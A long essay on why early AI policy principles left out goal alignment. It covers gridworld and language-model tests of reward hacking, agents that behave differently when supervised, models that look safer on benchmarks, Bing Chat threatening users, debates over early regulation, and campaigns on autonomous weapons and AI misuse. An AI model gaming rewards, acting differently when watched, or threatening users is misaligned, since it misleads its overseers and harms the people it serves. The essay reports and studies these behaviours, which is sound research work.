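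In one test world from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, an agent earns reward for tomatoes that look watered, and it can make them all look watered by putting a bucket over its head. In another, a boat earns 3 points each time it crosses an arrow in the right direction, so it can keep scoring by going back and forth over one arrow without ever finishing a lap. In a third, the agent loses 30 points for taking a shortcut, but only while a supervisor is present. Leike and colleagues compared an agent that takes the shortcut only when unsupervised to the diesel cars that behaved differently during emissions tests.

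The incentive to cheat can be small. One world contains a box that the agent should not push into a corner. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reused five of the worlds, lists a visible score of 45 and a hidden score of 35 for the careless route, and 43 on both for the careful route. The careless route therefore earns the agent 2 more visible points but does 10 points' worth of damage that the visible score leaves out.

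Leike and colleagues trained two standard learning programs for a million steps each. In all four of these worlds, both programs earned high visible rewards but did badly on the hidden measure. This was expected, since neither program had any way to discover what the designers had left out of the reward.

It was a clear demonstration, but the gridworlds lacked what a conformity test needs. The hidden score existed only because the designers wrote one for each world, and they warned that it might not carry over even to other versions of the same problem. Nobody has such a score for a real product. The designers also left out problems about learning a reward from people, because these were too hard to express on a grid, so the field's main test suite did not test value learning at all.

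A regulator could perhaps have used the gridworlds to screen out bad algorithms, since a program that cheats at watering tomatoes is unlikely to be trustworthy elsewhere. But passing would have meant little because, as Leike and colleagues pointed out, a test suite cannot prove that an algorithm has no problems.

### The four questions, and whose values count

Value learning was better defined than corrigibility. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had stated the whole problem mathematically, although they assumed that the human has one fixed reward function and knows what it is.

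An inspector also could not measure how far a learned goal was from the true one without knowing the true one. The alternative was to look inside the machine, and Armstrong and Mindermann used a poker player called Alice to show how that might work. Alice has a strong hand and decides to call. She may want Bob's money and think her cards will win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think his confidence means his cards are better. Reading the steps of her reasoning would show which is true, but only if the reader knew what each step stood for, and neural networks in 2019 did not come with those labels.

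Without a measurement, nobody could set a sensible pass mark, and a simple accuracy score would have been misleading. A reward predictor might match people's judgments on 95% of clips, but an agent that maximises predicted reward will tend to find the cases the predictor gets wrong. Leike and colleagues similarly warned that an agent can exploit a slightly wrong learned reward wherever people have given too little feedback.

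An independent check would have required a second group to judge the behaviour, and they might well have disagreed with the first group. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

The mathematics also leaves open whose values the machine should learn. The cooperative game has one human, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mentioned groups with competing objectives only as an interesting extension. In Christiano and colleagues' main experiments, most of the judges were contractors given a one- or two-sentence task description, so the agents learned the researchers' goals secondhand. A credit-scoring system could learn the bank's wishes perfectly and still treat applicants in ways that they and the public would reject.

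No theorem was going to settle whose interests a product must serve, and it is unfair to hold the lack of an answer against the researchers alone. Legislators routinely decide such questions. Drafters listed fairness even though it raised a similar dispute.

### Faults an engineer would recognise

There is a good reply to all this, which is that nobody needed value learning in order to write about the fault it was meant to cure. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, had already described misaligned goals as a kind of engineering accident, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. They saw no need to invoke superintelligence, and thought that doing so could make the discussion speculative and imprecise. Their office-cleaning robot can go wrong in five ways:

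- It knocks over a vase because that is the quicker route (negative side effects).
- It covers a mess, or switches off its own vision, so that it finds nothing to clean (reward hacking).
- It cannot ask about every object, so it may treat a stray phone like a sweet wrapper (scalable oversight).
- It experiments with a wet mop in an electrical socket (safe exploration).
- It uses methods from one workplace in another where they are dangerous (distributional shift).

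This is close to the language of product safety. A drafter could have turned the second item into a duty for developers to write down what their system is scored on, list the ways it could score well without doing the job, and test for them. An inspector could have checked that the developer had done this, without measuring anybody's values.

Amodei and colleagues reported a sizeable body of earlier work on exploration and distributional shift, but less on side effects and reward hacking, where they called their own suggestions preliminary. The EU draft covered unexpected situations but not wrong objectives, where the research was thinnest. A defender of the drafters can therefore fairly say that they used the research that was ready.

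Still, although the remedies were preliminary, the description of the fault was clear enough for a general reader to follow in 2016. Russell's remark about rules that carry no weight applies to regulation with legal force, whereas the EU guidelines were voluntary and included safety without waiting for a precise meaning. The state of value learning explains why no list required machines to learn human values, but not why none warned about systems that meet their targets in ways nobody wanted.

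### Where the methods stand in 2026

Learning from human judgements has since moved from simulators into the standard training of language models. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, review that work as a form of inverse reinforcement learning, in which developers build neural reward models from human data. Researchers have also returned to learning from demonstrations. Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, derived an explicit reward from experts' answers, using a small set of human-readable features, and models trained on it improved. They also trained a single model to adapt its answers to the preferences of different audiences, which partly answers the question of whose values count.

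A readable reward would show an inspector what the trainers rewarded, but the model may have learned something else. In *AI Regulation*, Russell told a US Senate hearing that with language models "we don't even know what their objectives are". Researchers have tried to work backwards from a trained model to its reward, but they face the old problem that infinitely many reward functions fit the same behaviour. *Learning from Failures* (2025) concentrates on the cases that a reconstruction gets wrong, which narrows the range of possible rewards but does not reduce it to one.

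*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language models on text versions of the gridworlds. With no training on the tasks, leading models earned high visible rewards in several worlds while failing the hidden objectives. In the interruption world, the models with high hidden scores had misunderstood their surroundings, so an inspector who looked only at the score would have passed them for the wrong reason. Further reinforcement learning, on models of up to 14 billion parameters, did not correct the failures.

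A regulator today can require an outside laboratory to test a model for a specified behaviour and can limit how often that behaviour may occur. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) calls such tests filters. They reveal nothing about behaviour outside the situations they cover. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a proof by Agarwal that a finite number of observations cannot, in general, certify alignment over an unlimited range of inputs. It also cites evidence that models trained on descriptions of safety evaluations refuse harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks, which may make them look safer than they are.

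The proof applies to general certificates, so engineers may still be able to verify a restricted system or a narrow property of a larger one. But nobody can yet certify that a general-purpose model's goals match what people intend.

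## The case for holding back: warnings against early regulation and alarming publicity

Between 2016 and 2020, several influential people who worried about advanced AI advised others in the field not to push for specific policies yet, even though a researcher could have warned policy drafters in two sentences about AI systems that meet their targets in unwanted ways.

If researchers followed that advice, drafters may have lacked text that those researchers could have written. Most of the advice, however, was about laws, publicity and careers, and it didn't rule out work on the broad principles the drafters were writing. The advice probably kept some newcomers out of policy work, but it does little to explain why no list of principles had a sentence on goal alignment.

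### Five texts from one small circle

Carrick Flynn (2017) stated the advice most plainly in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, an essay for people in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use their money and careers to do the most good. Flynn had been the main recruiter at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) for over a year and managed its AI strategy programme, though the essay gave personal views. Flynn reported a "wide consensus" among people in the movement that, apart from a few safe recommendations, it was "important not to act or propose concrete policy in this space prematurely".

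Four other texts from the same years deal with the question:

- Karnofsky, in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), explained why Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, was making AI risk a priority.
- Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, described what good policy for superintelligent machines would look like. They had a first version by 2016.
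- Brundage, in *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, advised readers of 80,000 Hours, a careers service connected with effective altruism. The guide was out by September 2017.
- Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, set a research agenda for the Centre for the Governance of AI, which was then part of FHI.

These people read each other's drafts. Flynn thanked Karnofsky, Dafoe and Brundage for comments, and Dafoe later thanked Flynn and Karnofsky. The "wide consensus" may therefore have existed only within a small group, and the agreement between their texts is weaker evidence than it would be if they had written independently. They also had different reasons for caution, some of which apply to official principles much better than others.

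### Laws that are hard to take back

Flynn listed policy questions that the field could not yet answer. Should governments tighten or loosen intellectual property law for machine learning? Should they set up a national AI laboratory? Should developers face strict liability for accidents, paying for the damage even if they took reasonable care? Strict liability might make developers more careful but also give them a reason to hide near misses.

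Someone who successfully lobbies for the wrong law will find it difficult to go back to the same legislators soon afterwards and ask for the opposite one. Flynn therefore wanted people to wait until the overall picture was clear and then lobby hard.

Flynn had heard thoughtful people argue, tentatively, that government regulation, antitrust law and wide attention to AI risk might do harm, and that invasive surveillance and weaker cyber security might do good. Flynn found all of these arguments counter-intuitive but at least minimally plausible, and a group that cannot rule them out is in a poor position to propose legislation.

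Ben Garfinkel, who commented on Flynn's draft, thought the field needed a good list of the ways AI might develop. Researchers could then say that a policy would help in scenarios A and B but not in C. For instance, regulators may be able to learn from small accidents if AI improves gradually, but they may not have that chance if it improves in one jump.

The work of Bostrom and colleagues shows how far the research was from a draft law. They asked how the arrival of superintelligence should change people's priorities, whatever their politics. For example, it matters little today whether a poor state gives 0.1% of its income in foreign aid or nothing, but if the state became so rich that 0.1% could give everyone in the world an excellent life, the choice would matter enormously. From such arguments they derived a list of desirable properties for future policy, including preventing the mistreatment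 of digital minds. They left concrete proposals as "a task for further research".

One item on their list is techniques to ensure that superintelligent AI "behaves as intended". This is goal alignment under another name, and the wording is close to the phrase from Bostrom's White House submission that appeared in the EU draft. So the group did have words for alignment, but they had applied them to a kind of machine that most drafters thought was decades away.

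The argument about reversal is a good one for liability law, but it is much weaker for a list of voluntary principles, which drafters can revise, as the OECD later did. Wording does spread from one list to another, so a clumsy clause on goal alignment might have spread too, but it would still have been easier to correct than a bad statute.

### Headlines, and the scientists who read them

Karnofsky took the risk seriously. Open Philanthropy was about to spend more senior staff time on it than on any other cause, and he thought there was at least a 10% chance that within 20 years AI would change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution had. One of the dangers he listed was a mismatch between the goals programmers intend and the goals they formally specify.

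Yet Karnofsky also thought it was "easy to do harm while trying to do good". People who try to raise the profile of AI risk may lead the media to portray it crudely or inaccurately, which may lead to "premature and/or counterproductive regulation". Karnofsky believed inaccurate coverage had already started.

Goal alignment is easy to distort in this way. A newspaper can illustrate a robot uprising more easily than it can explain the difference between a clean floor and a camera image of one. Readers may then conclude that only a conscious or malicious machine is dangerous, although the cleaning robot is neither.

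Bad coverage could also put off scientists. Karnofsky wanted top AI researchers to lead the thinking about the risks, but saw little overlap between them and the people at AI-risk organisations. Their field gave them little incentive to take an interest, and being associated with killer robots would probably have made them more reluctant. Officials who want a technical opinion on AI tend to ask well-known AI researchers, so researchers who thought the subject was silly would probably pass that view on to the people drafting policy.

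This is a reason to avoid alarming people, as Amodei and colleagues had done in 2016 by describing misaligned goals as ordinary engineering accidents, but it is a weak reason to stay out of a consultation. A calm submission to a committee is unlikely to make headlines, and Kozak's letter to the White House about robots that cover up messes shows that someone could explain the problem to officials without mentioning superintelligence.

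### Starting a race by warning about one

People who warn about advanced AI are also telling governments that it will be extremely powerful, and a government may act only on that part of the message. Dafoe thought the mere perception of AI's military or economic potential could lead states to take over its development and spend heavily on a race. Developers in a race would have less time for safety, which would make misaligned AI more likely.

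A made-up example shows why. Two laboratories are about to release similar systems. The first to release earns 100 and the second earns 20. If they release together, each has an even chance of coming first, so each expects to earn 60 on average. A laboratory that skips safety tests releases sooner but has a 10% chance of a disaster that leaves it with nothing. Testing cuts that chance to 1%. The table shows a laboratory's expected earnings.

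| | The rival tests | The rival skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory tests | 59.4 | 19.8 |
| The laboratory skips the tests | 90 | 54 |

Each laboratory earns more by skipping the tests, whatever its rival does. Both therefore skip them and expect to earn 54 each, instead of the 59.4 each they could have expected if both had tested. Skipping the tests also exposes everyone else to a much higher risk of disaster.

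Dafoe's main historical example was Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957. American intelligence agencies already knew about Soviet progress, and the Eisenhower administration, which did not want a space race, tried to persuade the public that the launch was insignificant. Within months, public alarm had changed American technology policy anyway, and the government had set up the research agency now called DARPA. Dafoe recommended studying how the public might react to AI, including reactions that could lead to "overly reactive policy and regulation".

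Dafoe also asked what might be AI's equivalent of the Einstein–Szilard letter, in which two physicists warned President Roosevelt in 1939 that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Their warning helped to start the American programme to build one. Flynn made the general point that it is "much easier to start an arms race than to stop it".

By the time Flynn wrote this, however, others were already talking about a race. China had published a national AI strategy a few months earlier, and President Putin had just spoken publicly about AI's strategic importance. Researchers at Oxford could avoid adding to the excitement, but they could not keep governments from taking an interest in AI. A clause telling developers to check that a credit-scoring system pursues the right goal probably would not have alarmed military leaders either.

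### Experts before proposals

Brundage's reason to wait was more practical. He thought research was probably worth more than advocacy for the time being, "given the limited set of good proposals currently available to promote", though advocacy might become critical later, once there were more good proposals. He estimated that less than 10% of work on AI policy dealt with the highly capable systems of the future, while a larger and faster-growing share dealt with things like drones and driverless cars.

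Flynn thought there were few proposals because few people could do "disentanglement research", which means taking a question so vague that nobody knows how to study it and breaking it into questions that ordinary researchers can answer. Flynn named Bostrom as someone who did it superbly, admitted to having tried it and failed, and knew no way to recognise the talent except by past success. Much of the practical policy work was, in Flynn's view, "necessarily on hold" until such people had made progress.

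Most people who wanted to help, even very talented ones, would therefore have to wait. Flynn encouraged them to study, build careers and get into influential positions, especially in the American federal government. The field might need many of them at once, for only a short period, and they should be ready for it.

This advice continued into the 2020s. *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation*, a careers post from November 2021, recommends spending the first few years learning, meeting people and doing research "rather than pushing for a specific proposal". It warns that newcomers can easily make things worse by accident, and refers to the "unilateralist's curse".

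The curse affects any group whose members can each act alone. Suppose ten people could each launch a harmful campaign, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly believing that it would do good. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one launches it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A group of sensible people will therefore make this kind of mistake quite often unless they consult each other first.

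That is a sound reason to check with colleagues before starting a public campaign. It doesn't apply well to a consultation, where one person's mistake does not take effect by itself. The EU experts could ignore any comment they thought foolish.

### What the advice allowed

Flynn thought there were three or four things that people could safely recommend to governments already:

1. Fund safety research.
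2. Commit to a common good principle.
3. Avoid arms races.
4. More tentatively, fund joint research projects between governments, in fairly neutral countries and with open membership.

One reviewer thought even this short list might be controversial, and Brundage doubted the fourth item because a big new project could leak information and make AI more political. Governments could instead subsidise developers who opened themselves to inspection, though Brundage saw drawbacks to that too.

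The second item is the kind of principle drafters were already collecting. The House of Lords committee, for example, put the common good first on its list in 2018. So Flynn did not object to principles in general, and a researcher who proposed one on goal alignment would not obviously have broken the consensus. But Flynn's list includes no such principle and deals with alignment only in the first item, as something for governments to fund rather than something for developers to do.

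Dafoe went further, arguing that researchers should want to embed now the principles and mechanisms that would matter in the long term, "while the stakes are relatively low". He also thought an international agency for AI safety standards was feasible and almost certainly worth pursuing. Brundage similarly believed that some questions were easier to settle before people had fixed views and interests to defend.

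Dafoe's agenda came out on 27 August 2018, less than four months before the EU experts published their draft. Anyone in the field who wanted to propose a principle to the experts could have quoted the agenda in support.

### Objections at the time

Some of Flynn's readers disagreed as soon as the essay appeared. The most thorough reply came from a commenter who claimed an inside view of Washington and drew the opposite conclusion from Flynn's point that early decisions are hard to undo. The commenter argued that this gives lasting influence to the people who make those decisions, most of whom cared less about safety than Flynn's readers did. Think tanks were hiring AI staff, and officials were paying attention. If the AI strategists stayed silent, governments would still make policy, but the result would be "less considered policy".

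The same commenter listed several advantages of starting early:

- Officials who first heard about AI as a safety problem might go on thinking of it that way, rather than as a military advantage.
- Once a proposal was public, other people would help to improve it.
- Mistakes would do less damage while AI was still weak, and the field could learn from them.

Another reader doubted that the research would ever make policy goals clear enough, and argued that because the chance to act in some areas might last only one to five years, it could be better to try something and adjust to the results. A reader with experience of medicine objected to the method, saying that somebody who had worked in the medical establishment for years could refute the theories of ten clever outsiders in minutes. On this view, people who wanted to influence governments would learn more by working with officials on smaller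 problems than by perfecting a theory in Oxford.

That objection is directly relevant to the official lists. A researcher who had spent 2017 helping a ministry with driverless cars would have known what a usable clause looked like and whom to send it to.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) makes a related case against waiting, in response to politicians and academics who want stronger evidence of harm before they regulate AI. Hadfield-Menell had earlier led the work on the off-switch game. The paper distinguishes substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which govern how they do it. For example, banning a food ingredient is a substantive rule, while requiring companies to print nutrition facts is a process rule.

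Casper and colleagues argue that uncertainty is a reason to adopt process rules, since these can produce the missing evidence. As an example of what happens without such rules, they cite Microsoft's Bing Chat, which threatened some users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the product but never published a report on what had gone wrong, so outside researchers could not learn from the failure.

Flynn's questions about national laboratories and liability mostly concern the substance of policy, and it was reasonable to find them hard. A process rule requiring a record of what a system is scored on, and how it might score well without doing its job, would be useful whether AI develops gradually or suddenly. People could therefore have proposed it without first finishing the list of scenarios.

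### Too few people, or people told to wait

The field was so small that its researchers might have stayed out of drafting policy even if nobody had advised them to. Brundage listed eight places that were doing serious long-term policy research or were likely to do so soon, and called the list "nearly comprehensive". Three of them, DeepMind, Google Brain and OpenAI, are companies or laboratories that build AI. Another, the Centre for the Governance of AI, had "several researchers" working on these questions.

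Lack of money seems to have been a smaller problem than lack of staff. OpenAI alone had over $1 billion in funding commitments, though it needed much of that to build AI. Karnofsky described senior staff time as scarcer than money at Open Philanthropy, and was not sure of finding very large grants to make that year. Flynn reported that FHI had to fill four operations posts within months and that other organisations had similar shortages. The staff shortage had not improved much by 2019. FHI then had dozens of topics that could each have occupied an organisation, and a typical one got perhaps a fifth of one junior person's time.

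The field had plenty of volunteers, however. Flynn called the talent in the movement "astounding and humbling" and complained that the field was underusing it. The field lacked posts, managers and well-defined questions. FHI was recruiting people who could do Bostrom's kind of work or had particular expertise, such as knowledge of Chinese politics, and Flynn told most of the others to prepare for later. An organisation that wanted to help draft policy might have hired some of them to follow the work in Brussels and Paris.

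The advice to hold back was therefore partly responsible for the shortage of proposals. Having few proposals was a reason not to hire people to promote them, but with few people talking to officials, researchers were slow to learn which proposals officials could use.

A staff shortage is not a full explanation either. Anyone could comment on the EU draft, and somebody could have written two sentences on goal alignment in an afternoon. Belfield and Avin found time to advise the EU group from Cambridge.

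### Second thoughts after ChatGPT

Flynn's essay is now labeled "No longer endorsed", without an explanation. By 2023 many others in the field were reconsidering too. ChatGPT had made AI a mainstream political subject within months, and people asked in online debates why a field that had predicted powerful AI for two decades had so little ready to tell the public or governments.

Some critics said the funders were so afraid of backing the wrong person that they rarely paid anyone they didn't already know well to meet officials. In the critics' view, the funders were not policy specialists, knew the United States much better than other countries, and had too little staff time to make up for these gaps. If so, this would have been a particular handicap in 2018 and 2019, when the most detailed official list was being written in Brussels. The critics also said that the field had enough ideas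 to begin with, and would get better ones only by trying them out on policymakers.

Others complained that too many of the people who had gone to Washington had concentrated on becoming influential, roughly as Flynn had advised, and too few on working out what governments should do about catastrophic risk. Defenders replied that these people were in the right jobs when governments finally became interested, and could now lead the work.

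Another explanation is that many people in the field had expected the first very capable AI to arrive suddenly, perhaps from a small group working in secret. Anyone who believed that had little reason to spend years on legislation, because a law would not constrain such a group in time. Some also distrusted mass persuasion and thought it would make people in the field think less clearly.

The field's defenders also had a good case. They pointed out that the field had been tiny, and that moving technical researchers into public relations would have wasted their time on work they were often bad at. Before ChatGPT, voters cared far more about the economy and health care than about AI, and a communications plan written in 2015 would have gone out of date several times. Some of the slower work had also produced results. Toby Ord of FHI spent those years writing *The Precipice*, a book on existential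 risk that had readers at the United Nations. By 2023 newspapers were taking the danger seriously and the British government was paying for safety research.

This justifies the field's approach to publicity better than its absence from the drafting. Researchers may well have been unable to change public opinion in 2018, but the EU experts had already agreed to spend months discussing what AI systems should be like, and nobody had to win over voters first.

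Events also supported the commenter who had predicted that governments would act without the field. China regulated recommendation algorithms and the European Commission proposed its AI Act before catastrophic risk was a common political concern.

### Whether anybody stayed silent because of it

Restraint explains the missing clause only if somebody was able and willing to propose it but decided against it because of the advice. Flynn's essay appeared almost a year after the White House report, so it cannot have kept anyone out of the consultation for that report. MIRI did respond to the consultation, and one of its recommendations was against broad regulation, so an organisation could favour restraint and still write to the government.

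People close to the authors also took part in official work. Dafoe thanked Jaan Tallinn, one of the 52 EU experts, for comments on the agenda, and Bostrom and colleagues also thanked him. Jason Matheny, who had worked at FHI, helped lead the group that wrote the American government's AI research plan in 2016. Matheny later founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, which Flynn joined as a research fellow, according to Brookings' short profile *Carrick Flynn*.

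The advice is more likely to have affected people at the start of their careers. It came from a recruiter at one of the few institutions that could have employed them, and a careers service gave similar guidance. One commenter told Flynn that the essay had drawn attention to the problem and discouraged readers from helping with it. In 2020 another asked whether the situation had changed after three years. Without the advice, a few of these people might have spent 2018 writing proposals, but they would still have needed technical researchers' help to say anything precise about goal alignment.

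Flynn and Brundage were writing for people who wanted to work on policy, and none of these warnings was aimed at technical alignment researchers. The researchers studying off switches and reward functions had other jobs and little professional reason to write to a ministry. That is enough to explain their absence from the drafting, even without the warnings against early regulation.

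## The case that effort went into misuse and autonomous weapons instead

The AI-risk organisations engaged with governments despite the warnings against early policy work. In 2015 several of their leaders backed an open letter on autonomous weapons. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) showed diplomats a film about killer drones, and in 2018 researchers at Oxford and Cambridge led a long report on how criminals, terrorists and states could misuse AI. All three were about people using AI to do harm, and none called for governments to make developers check whether a system's own goals were right.

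The field may have had the people and contacts to influence official principles, but used them on misuse and autonomous weapons instead. This explanation is partly true, but the people who wrote about misuse also knew about misaligned goals. They described the problem in a sentence and deliberately left it out of their recommendations. Including it would have taken very little extra work, so their reason was more how they divided up the subject than a lack of time.

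### A ban on weapons that pick their own targets

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. Governments discuss them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with separate protocols for particular kinds of weapon, such as blinding lasers. The talks had already started when AI researchers joined in with an open letter. The letter followed a meeting in Geneva in April 2015, and the AI expert Toby Walsh said the aim was to "help move the UN talks along" (Communications of the ACM, 2015).

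Stuart Russell came up with the idea for the letter, according to GBH's *Researchers Warn Against Autonomous Weapons Arms Race* (2015). He and Walsh announced it in July 2015 at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. Tegmark wrote in *Open letter on AI weapons* (2015) that FLI had helped to organise it and that more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers had signed. By January 2016 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of advocacy groups, counted 3,037 researchers and more than 17,000 other people as signatories. According to CSER's *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015), the signatories included Tallinn and Price, who had helped to found CSER.

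The signatories wanted a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", which would still have allowed defensive systems and human-supervised weapons. They also warned against starting a military AI arms race. Flynn later listed avoiding arms races among the few things people could safely recommend, so even the most cautious people in the field had little reason to object.

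Two years later FLI and Russell released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which swarms of tiny armed drones hunt down and kill people. Cussins (2017) reported for FLI, in *AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN*, that Russell presented the film in Geneva at an event the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots held during the treaty talks. According to the news site Common Dreams (2017), the purpose was to pressure the government experts meeting there that week.

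Russell told Gizmodo that ministers and military lawyers were "stuck in the 1950s", arguing about whether a machine could ever be truly autonomous, a question he thought irrelevant. His later objection to vague rules about "safe and controllable" AI does not apply to autonomous weapons, because an investigator can check whether a person approved an attack without defining autonomy.

The film had more than 70 million views by late 2021, according to the Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *Slaughterbots Sequel Warns of Widespread Proliferation of Lethal AI* (2021). It was the kind of alarming publicity Karnofsky had worried about. Jones (2021), in *Special Newsletter*, acknowledged on FLI's behalf that some critics had called the scenario unrealistic. At the 2017 talks, India's disarmament ambassador, Amandeep Gill, said that "the robots are not taking over the world", according to Digital Trends.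 Russell was objecting to drones that do what their owners want, but even a campaign about misuse did not protect the field from talk of robot uprisings.

### Where the weapons talks stand in 2026

The campaign has not won its treaty. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, wanted negotiations to begin by the end of 2026. In November he urged delegates from more than 120 countries to work toward a binding agreement with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries had proposed opening negotiations at that month's review conference in Geneva. But the convention's members decide by consensus, so any country can block an agreement (ABC News, 2026, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*).

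*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a report from an advocacy group, describes how the text was weakened. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. At about 2 a.m. on the last day, the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions. The countries agreed to keep working on a text until 2028 without deciding whether it would be binding.

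The campaign against autonomous weapons had thousands of expert signatures, a famous film and the support of most governments, and it still could not overcome Russian and American opposition to a treaty. Its failure is a reason to doubt that better-organised alignment researchers would have got what they wanted. But a weapons treaty is much harder to win than a sentence in a voluntary list of principles, and no government had a veto over the EU guidelines.

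### Twenty-six authors on malicious use

In February 2017 FHI and CSER helped run a two-day workshop in Oxford on "bad actor risks" in AI. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) presented the conclusions a year later. Eleven of the 26 authors worked at FHI or CSER and three at OpenAI. Others came from universities, a computer security company, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defends civil liberties online, and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. FLI paid part of the cost.

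Flynn co-wrote the report only months after warning others not to propose concrete policy prematurely. The report mostly followed that advice. Brundage and colleagues wanted to point out subjects for further study, and avoided "highly specific technical or policy proposals" that might not work.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* considered only technology that existed, at least as an early demonstration, or was plausible within five years. It also covered only cases involving an attacker, meaning a person or organisation that uses AI, or breaks into an AI system, to undermine someone else's security.

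Their central argument was that AI removes a trade-off that limits attackers today, between reaching many people and tailoring the attack to each one. Phishing, in which criminals send messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money, is an example. To use made-up numbers, a million identical messages might fool one person in 100,000, or ten people in total. A hundred messages, each based on research into one person, might fool one in ten, which is also ten people, but they take weeks of skilled work. If software can do the research and writing, the criminal can send 100,000 personal messages. Even if these fool only one person in twenty, they will produce 5,000 victims.

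Brundage and colleagues sorted the threats into three groups and illustrated some of them with short stories:

- **Digital.** Jackie manages a security robot that its manufacturer guarantees against hacking. Software studies her online profile and works out that she likes model trains. She opens a brochure from a model shop, which infects her computer, and the attackers get her password to the robot.
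- **Physical.** A cleaning robot slips into a ministry's car park at night and joins the ministry's own robots, which are the same make. The next day it sweeps corridors and collects litter until it sees the finance minister, drives toward her and explodes.
- **Political.** Governments use AI to watch their citizens, and propagandists use it to write targeted messages and fake videos. Face-swapped videos, or "deepfakes", began to spread online while the authors were writing.

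They made four main recommendations:

1. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers on malicious uses.
2. AI researchers should take the possible misuse of their work seriously, and contact the relevant people when they can foresee harm.
3. The field should borrow good practice from areas with more experience, such as computer security.
4. More kinds of people should join the discussion, including ethicists, businesses and the general public.

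They also listed questions for further research, including whether AI researchers should sometimes delay or withhold a publication, as computer security researchers do when they find a flaw that criminals could exploit.

### What the authors left to others

Brundage and colleagues knew about misaligned goals. They described AI safety as the effort to ensure that systems "reliably achieve the goals their designers and users intend", which is essentially goal alignment. They excluded that field because it studies unintended harm rather than the deliberate harm they were writing about. They also excluded races in which developers neglect safety, although they called such threats "real, important, and urgent".

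The problem still appears in a few places. Brundage and colleagues listed flaws in the design of a system's goals among the weaknesses that attackers could exploit, and cited the paper by Amodei and colleagues that described reward hacking. In an appendix on proving mathematically that software works, they noted that the properties people want from AI are often hard to specify in advance. In the conclusion, they said others had covered accidents with highly capable AI at length, then discussed the possibility that people might one day give such systems dangerous goals on purpose.

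A fifth recommendation, that developers should test whether their systems pursue the intended goals, would have taken only a paragraph, and Amodei, a co-author, could have written it. The authors could fairly reply that a report covering everything would persuade nobody, and that a narrow subject helped 26 people with many disagreements to finish. Even so, people who understood alignment wrote this report partly for policymakers, and it included no recommendations on alignment.

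The workshop probably took little of the technical researchers' time. Armstrong, Hadfield-Menell, Leike and Amodei all attended, but two days in Oxford can't explain why they wrote no clause on goal alignment. Their attendance shows that alignment researchers would come to a policy meeting if somebody organised one. FLI had held such a meeting on a wider range of subjects at Asilomar a month earlier, so the AI-risk organisations had not given up on alignment in favour of misuse.

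Russell is a better example of effort that went into other issues. He led a research centre devoted to alignment, but in Geneva he spoke to diplomats as a campaigner against armed drones. The centre publicised the film, and CHAI's *Stuart Russell Works with Future of Life Institute* (2017) mentions discussions at major think tanks among the film's results. An alignment researcher could clearly get officials' attention, at least with a subject they found easy to understand.

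### Why misuse was easier to take to a ministry

Brundage and colleagues said they chose misuse because earlier work on AI and society had neglected it, paying more attention to unintended problems such as biased algorithms. There are also good reasons to think that officials would find misuse easier to deal with, though Brundage and colleagues did not say this.

Misuse has a culprit, such as someone who sends an infected brochure or hides a bomb, and the police know what to do about that person. If a cleaning robot hides crumbs, though, nobody wanted it to, and a court would have to decide whether its makers had been negligent.

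Governments also had laws they could extend. Hacking was already a crime, so Brundage and colleagues could suggest widening its legal definition to cover new attacks, such as corrupting the data a system learns from. The weapons convention already had five protocols, so campaigners could ask for a sixth. Interior ministries dealt with terrorism, and foreign ministries sent ambassadors to disarmament talks. An official convinced by the case for goal alignment would have had no obvious colleague to pass it to, except perhaps a product safety regulator.

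The evidence for misuse was recent and easy to understand. Islamic State had attacked people with cheap hobby drones, and hackers had stopped a Jeep on a busy highway. In contrast, Amodei and colleagues had explained reward hacking largely through an imaginary office robot.

Work on misuse could also produce contacts that would be useful later. People at the Oxford workshop worried that officials with little technical knowledge would write bad rules, and that researchers would avoid the subject for fear of damaging their field's reputation, losing funding or provoking premature regulation. Each problem makes the other worse, and the report's first two recommendations were meant to break the cycle. The report proved useful in Brussels a year later, when CSER's *Response to the European Commission’s High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) drew on its four research priorities.

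### What officials may have learned from it

An official who watched the film and read the report might have concluded that AI is dangerous when the wrong people have it. The natural remedies are to keep attackers out, restrict access to powerful tools and punish offenders. But even if the cleaning robot were secure and its owner honest, it would still drag the rug over the crumbs. A developer who had learned to think only about bad users would see no reason to check for this.

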